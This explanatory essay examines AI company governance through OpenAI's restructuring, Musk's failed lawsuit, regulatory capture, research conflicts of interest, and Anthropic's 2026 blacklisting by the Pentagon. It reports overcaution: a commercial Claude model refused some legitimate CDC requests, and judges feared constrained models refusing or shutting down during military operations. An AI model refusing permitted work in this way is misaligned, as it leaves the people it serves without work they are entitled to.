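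Tallarita thought a detailed contract wouldn't solve the problem either. It could forbid a company from selling its technology to a for-profit firm or giving its executives stock options, but it couldn't specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to fire her. Directors need discretion, so outsiders need a way to put pressure on them. He proposed that AI companies disclose as much as listed companies do, and give outsiders the legal power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it. He admitted that designing such an incentive might be impossible.

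The usual enforcer for a nonprofit is a state attorney general. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA, explained on Capitalisn't (*Profit or Purpose*, 2025) that Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's because most of its assets were there. Either could sue, and she thought they could replace the board. But she told Zingales that insurance would probably cover a director's personal penalties unless the director had been totally negligent. She also said that public benefit status would be "good PR" if its purpose was only an aspiration.

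Tallarita considered attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. Chan Loui mentioned a possible substitute, "special-interest standing", which lets a group with an interest in a charity's purpose sue on the public's behalf, though courts rarely allow it. Zingales suggested that OpenAI's early employees might be able to sue for breach of contract. Chan Loui had said that nine of the first ten researchers to receive offers accepted much lower pay than Google or Microsoft would have given them, because they cared how AI was developed.

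McLean suggested that if OpenAI shut down to honour its mission, careless rivals would carry on, so perhaps it could do more good by staying in the race. Zingales answered that OpenAI's charter already covered this by promising that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and help it, if that rival came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He called the affair an attempt at "private regulation" and concluded that charters, attorneys general, lawsuits and fiduciary duty "all crumble in front of billions of dollars".

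### The attorneys general's conditions

Six months later, the attorneys general had done better than he expected. OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to fund work in areas such as health and education. The two offices obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan, compares the structures.

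| | Before the change | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None | Appoints directors, can halt releases |
| Nonprofit decides what happens to AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

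The nonprofit's safety and security committee, whose chair cannot sit on the company's board, can halt a release. The attorneys general receive 21 days' notice of any deal that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and they can hire experts to assess it at OpenAI's expense. If the nonprofit's directors neglect the mission, the attorneys general can act against them.

These conditions confirm part of Zingales's 2024 argument, because the strongest limits on OpenAI come from the attorneys general, not its new legal form. They also show that an outside authority can impose some of the constraints he thought a public benefit corporation lacked. On safety, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may balance its purpose against profit. Zingales had hoped on the podcast that the attorneys general would go further, replacing the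 board and keeping the old structure.

The new structure has a serious weakness, because all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. A director who votes to release a model on the company's behalf may later have to decide, for the nonprofit, whether to stop it. The Harvard chapter cites research suggesting that foundation-owned firms work better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Not For Private Gain points out that the duty to put the mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying.

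The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, so a founder who hopes to turn a charity into a business, as OpenAI did, now has reason to expect a large bill. That should reduce the second harm Zingales feared. It is unclear whether the charity got a fair price, because it gave up its right to all profits above the cap and OpenAI has not fully disclosed the terms under which the charity can receive more shares.

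### Musk's defeat

Musk withdrew his original lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. He wanted Altman off OpenAI's board and damages paid to its charitable arm. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and found that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

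According to FindLaw, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he had discovered the broken promises in 2022, but OpenAI produced evidence that he knew of the change by 2021. The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it. The verdict neither supports nor refutes Zingales's view that OpenAI abandoned its purpose.

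Murray and Andhov (2026) observe in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case counts against relying on donors to enforce a charity's mission. OpenAI changed gradually. It created the subsidiary in 2019, began charging for access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, and replaced most of the board that had fired Altman in 2023. A donor who sues after the first step has little proof of betrayal, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline to sue. Time limits protect defendants from stale claims, but they work less well when a charity departs from its mission gradually than when it breaks a single promise.

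Musk said he would appeal because the precedent would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving", The American Bazaar reported. This is the first harm Zingales described. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo used an analogy much like the donated building, comparing OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal. But the ruling was about deadlines, so it doesn't permit charities to do this, and its main effect is to give donors a reason to sue sooner.

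### The case against relying on self-regulation

Self-regulation means that a company or industry sets and enforces its own limits. Tallarita warned in 2024 that relying on it for AI could be "a fatal mistake". McDonnell and Rozenshtein are more hopeful about unusual company structures, but they think the greatest danger may be that such structures reassure regulators who ought to be doing more. They suggest combining these structures with government regulation. A government could apply lighter rules to companies with stronger governance, or appoint one or a few of a company's directors, who would learn what it was doing without controlling it.

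Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that legislators can keep up with AI. Writing in Fortune on the day of the verdict, he proposed a "social business judgment standard", under which courts would check how a company makes its safety decisions. The company would have to consult experts, record its reasons, name the people responsible and audit its own compliance. The standard would expose a board that ignored safety. It would do less about a board that studied a risk carefully, wrote everything down and took the risk for the money, because judges would still examine the process and not the decision.

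Tougher public rules also require a government that wants AI companies to be careful. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that a military race could make the government want this less, and in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company, not the government, asked for limits.

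## How business and government bend each other's decisions

### Money and political power

In "Towards a Political Theory of the Firm" (2017), Zingales argued that economists should treat large companies as political actors. The largest companies can change the law, but most theories of the firm take the law as given and explain how a company organises itself within it. He noted that some large companies have more lawyers than the US Justice Department and higher revenue than many national governments.

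Zingales warned of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that dominated Renaissance Florence. A company uses its profit to gain political influence and uses that influence to protect its profit, which then pays for more influence. Suppose a company that makes $1 billion a year spends $50 million on donations and lobbyists, who win a rule that keeps out a rival. If the rule adds $100 million a year to profit, the company can double its political spending and still make $1 billion. Stigler had explained why an industry wins a particular rule, and Zingales's argument explains why winning one may make it easier to win the next.

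Zingales did not think the loop was inevitable. Its strength depends on campaign finance law, the media, prevailing ideology and the independence of courts and prosecutors. He saw a danger in companies so strong that they write the rules for themselves, but also in a state so strong that it can take what companies earn, even without formally seizing the companies.

The paper covers large companies in general and doesn't measure how often the loop occurs. Its argument fits Google, which has made large profits for many years, better than it fits AI start-ups, which have to lobby with their investors' money.

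### Lobbying over AI rules

A company can lobby for regulation as well as against it. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should license the most powerful AI models. Suppose a licence cost $20 million in tests and paperwork. OpenAI could easily pay that, but it would put a start-up with $5 million in the bank out of business. The same licence might also prevent a disaster, so a leading company's support for a rule isn't proof of regulatory capture.

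In "AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage and Regulatory Capture" (2025), Filippo Lancieri, a member of ProMarket's editorial board, argues with Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to help their own industries, while companies try to exploit the rivalry between governments. If rules differ, a company can favour the country with the laxest ones, but companies face conflicting demands when every country insists on its own rules. They expect countries with similar interests to agree on common rules, though national rivalry will make this difficult. They reason from the history of fields such as privacy and competition law, and do not measure how much AI companies' lobbying has achieved.

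Officials can also accuse a company of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of doing this by spreading fear about AI. Anthropic advocates regulation, and some rules might favor it over its smaller rivals. But the accusation gave the administration a reason to dismiss the company's warnings without answering them.

### Research that depends on companies

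Legislators and judges rely on experts, so a company can influence rules by influencing research. Zingales described one way in a 2019 ProMarket article, "Uber and the Sherlock Holmes Principle". Uber controlled the data that economists needed to study the company, and could choose who received it.

Suppose ten economists ask a company for data, and it helps only the five whose projects seem likely to make it look good. All five may write honest and accurate papers, but a reader who sees only those papers will be misled about the company. Zingales's title refers to the story in which Holmes solves a case by noticing that a dog did not bark, and readers should likewise ask which papers are missing.

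He was writing about Uber, but AI developers hold similar data, including records of what people ask chatbots to do. Outside researchers have one advantage with AI, because they can test a public model themselves, but they can't reconstruct a company's private records of how millions of people use it.

Zingales and five co-authors ran a randomised survey of economists and a representative sample of the American public to study how readers react to conflicts of interest in research. Their working paper, *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri et al., 2025), reports that respondents trusted a paper's findings 28% less, on average, when its authors had a financial, professional or ideological conflict.

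Barrios and colleagues also estimated that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than an otherwise similar paper without a conflict. This is larger than the 28% fall when a conflict is disclosed because readers already suspect some conflicts before disclosure. Suppose a paper is worth 100 without a conflict and 61 with one, and a reader assumes that 40% of papers are conflicted. If she doesn't know whether a paper is conflicted, she will value it at about 84. If she then learns that it is, her valuation falls to 61, a drop of about 28%.

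The type of conflict strongly affected trust. According to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*, trust fell by about half when respondents learned that a company supplying data had the right to review the results, and rose by 12% when they learned that the company had waived that right. A university negotiating access to an AI company's data could therefore gain credibility by refusing to grant that right.

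The researchers checked their survey against citation and disclosure patterns in economics, earlier medical studies and simulations with language models. But the study measures how much people trust research with conflicts of interest, and that trust may be too low or too high. The study covers academic research in general and uses AI only as a research tool.

### Zingales's case against the blacklisting

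American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in defence work. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

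In a March ProMarket article, "Trump's Attack on Capitalism", Zingales called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic the most serious attack in American history on a company's freedom to follow its shareholders' wishes. He wrote that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits and then demanded their removal. He argued that the Pentagon, as the only buyer of national security services in the United States (a monopsony), may choose its suppliers but may not retaliate against them. He considered the boycott an abuse of this power and an antitrust violation by the state.

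He reminded conservatives that they had defended the right of the craft chain Hobby Lobby to act on its owners' religious values. He added that if the military needed Claude without limits, it could have used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defence orders priority. Because the government blacklisted Anthropic instead, he concluded that it wanted to punish the company.

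### How well the argument holds up

Zingales is right that the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits, but he made the demand to remove them look more sudden than it was. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two sides had been negotiating for months, partly about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

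The Pentagon's power over Anthropic came mostly from its power over other companies. Monopsony normally harms sellers through prices, as when a town's only grain mill pays farmers less because they have nowhere else to sell. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, and its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Yet the company feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, because many of its customers also sell to the military. A firm that earns $5 billion from the Pentagon and spends $50 million on Claude will give up Claude if it has to choose.

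The breadth of the ban therefore matters. Zingales wrote that military contractors could not use Anthropic's products at all. That matched Hegseth's post, but the formal designations were narrower.

| Government action in 2026 | What it restricted | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | A California judge blocked it |
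| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | The same judge blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 of the defence code | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | The same judge set it aside |
| Designation under a 2018 procurement security law | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' use in them | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

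Under the formal designations, a defence contractor could still use Claude for unrelated civilian work. Zingales's description was therefore broader than the final measures, but the post had already done damage. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and some contractors started looking for alternatives.

His comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is also imprecise. Congress restricted Huawei in 2018 through a different law from the two statutes Hegseth relied on. An early analysis by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found only one publicly reported use of those two statutes.

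The blacklisting hasn't ruined Anthropic either, and the company's revenue has kept growing. But the California court suspended most of the measures on 26 March, so revenue growth since then doesn't show what effect they would have had.

The antitrust claim fails as law. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks that had lost its contract accused the Postal Service of trying to create a monopoly in supplying them. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that antitrust law did not apply, because the Postal Service is part of the federal government and the government is not a "person" under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The Pentagon's exemption is even clearer because, unlike the Postal Service, it does not resemble a business. Zingales's economic point still holds, since a dominant buyer can do the same damage whether or not anyone can sue it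 for a monopoly offence. But Anthropic had to rely on the Constitution and on procurement and administrative law.

Hobby Lobby is a useful test of consistency but a poor precedent for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In 2014 the Supreme Court exempted closely held companies from a requirement to pay for contraceptive insurance that their owners opposed on religious grounds. The decision rested on a statute that protects religious exercise, whereas Anthropic's objections were ethical. Hobby Lobby also wanted an exemption from a general rule, while Anthropic wanted a customer to accept its terms. The Pentagon could go elsewhere, and a company needs no exemption to decline a sale. Anyone who believes that companies may have values should accept that Anthropic can refuse a sale, but that doesn't mean the Pentagon must buy on Anthropic's terms.

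The Defense Production Act is a less certain alternative than Zingales suggested. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms and that it sold no version of Claude without them. Using the Act would also have interfered more directly with shareholders' wishes, by compelling the company to do what it had refused. Zingales can still prefer the Act because Congress wrote it for such needs, whereas Hegseth's contractor ban had no basis in law.

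His claim that the government was asking Anthropic's executives to violate their fiduciary duty to shareholders is the hardest to reconcile with his earlier work. In 2024 he argued that a public benefit charter like Anthropic's barely constrains a board. On that view, Anthropic's directors could have studied the Pentagon's terms and accepted them with little legal risk.

The two positions are consistent only if "duty" means an obligation to pursue what shareholders want, whether or not it can be enforced. That is close to the theory Zingales developed with Oliver Hart, but they wanted companies to hold votes to learn what their shareholders want. Zingales pointed instead to Anthropic's founding purpose and cited no shareholder vote on the Pentagon's terms.

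Anthropic kept its promise at considerable cost, which is consistent with his pessimism about such companies because its founders were still in charge. He had said that this form of company works while they are.

### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Like Zingales, she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but objected to the punishment. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252 and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first.

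Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without those statements. It argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" created the risk, whatever the company said in public. Lin didn't believe this. The limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

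Timing can't settle the question, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the refusal and criticised the demand in the same public statement. The government's words are better evidence. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the risk had grown when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

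The government had also contradicted itself. Three days before announcing the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal finding, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin therefore supported Zingales's view that the measures were punitive. Her evidence included the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which Zingales had considered a lawful alternative.

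### The security case and the appeals ruling

The government had a serious argument regardless of Anthropic's opinions. Fox News reported that the Pentagon said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. In the government's view, the dispute was about whether elected officials or a private company should decide which lawful uses are acceptable.

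Michael said Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call during an operation to ask for an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

The only documented case of Claude's restrictions hindering government work came in 2025, when a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and defence users had a different version. Still, a refusal that only annoys a health agency could lead to deaths in combat. Writing for the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given this uncertainty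 too little weight.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, accepted much of this reasoning and voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is about an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. But the newer law also covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges could therefore assume that Anthropic meant well and still rule against it.

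Anthropic had shown that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. The appeals court's majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and making military operations fail.

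That is a good reason for the Pentagon to avoid depending on Anthropic, but it applies to some extent to every AI developer, since they all train their models. Lin had also noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before using it. Those tests would catch an obvious refusal more reliably than one that appears only in rare circumstances.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It held that the lack of advance notice had caused no harm, because Anthropic later put its case to Hegseth and lost.

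Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Her warning is close to Zingales's worry about monopsony, but his prediction that "no entrepreneur would invest" to supply the government without restraint on its buying power goes too far. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. More likely, the military will still find suppliers, but fewer of them will limit how it uses their products.

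The dispute may also involve favouritism. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. If he was right, political loyalty helped decide who won a large market, as in the loop Zingales described in 2017. But Amodei was not a neutral observer, and Lin based her ruling on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon.

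On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Granting the request would not by itself lift the designation, which has been in force since March.
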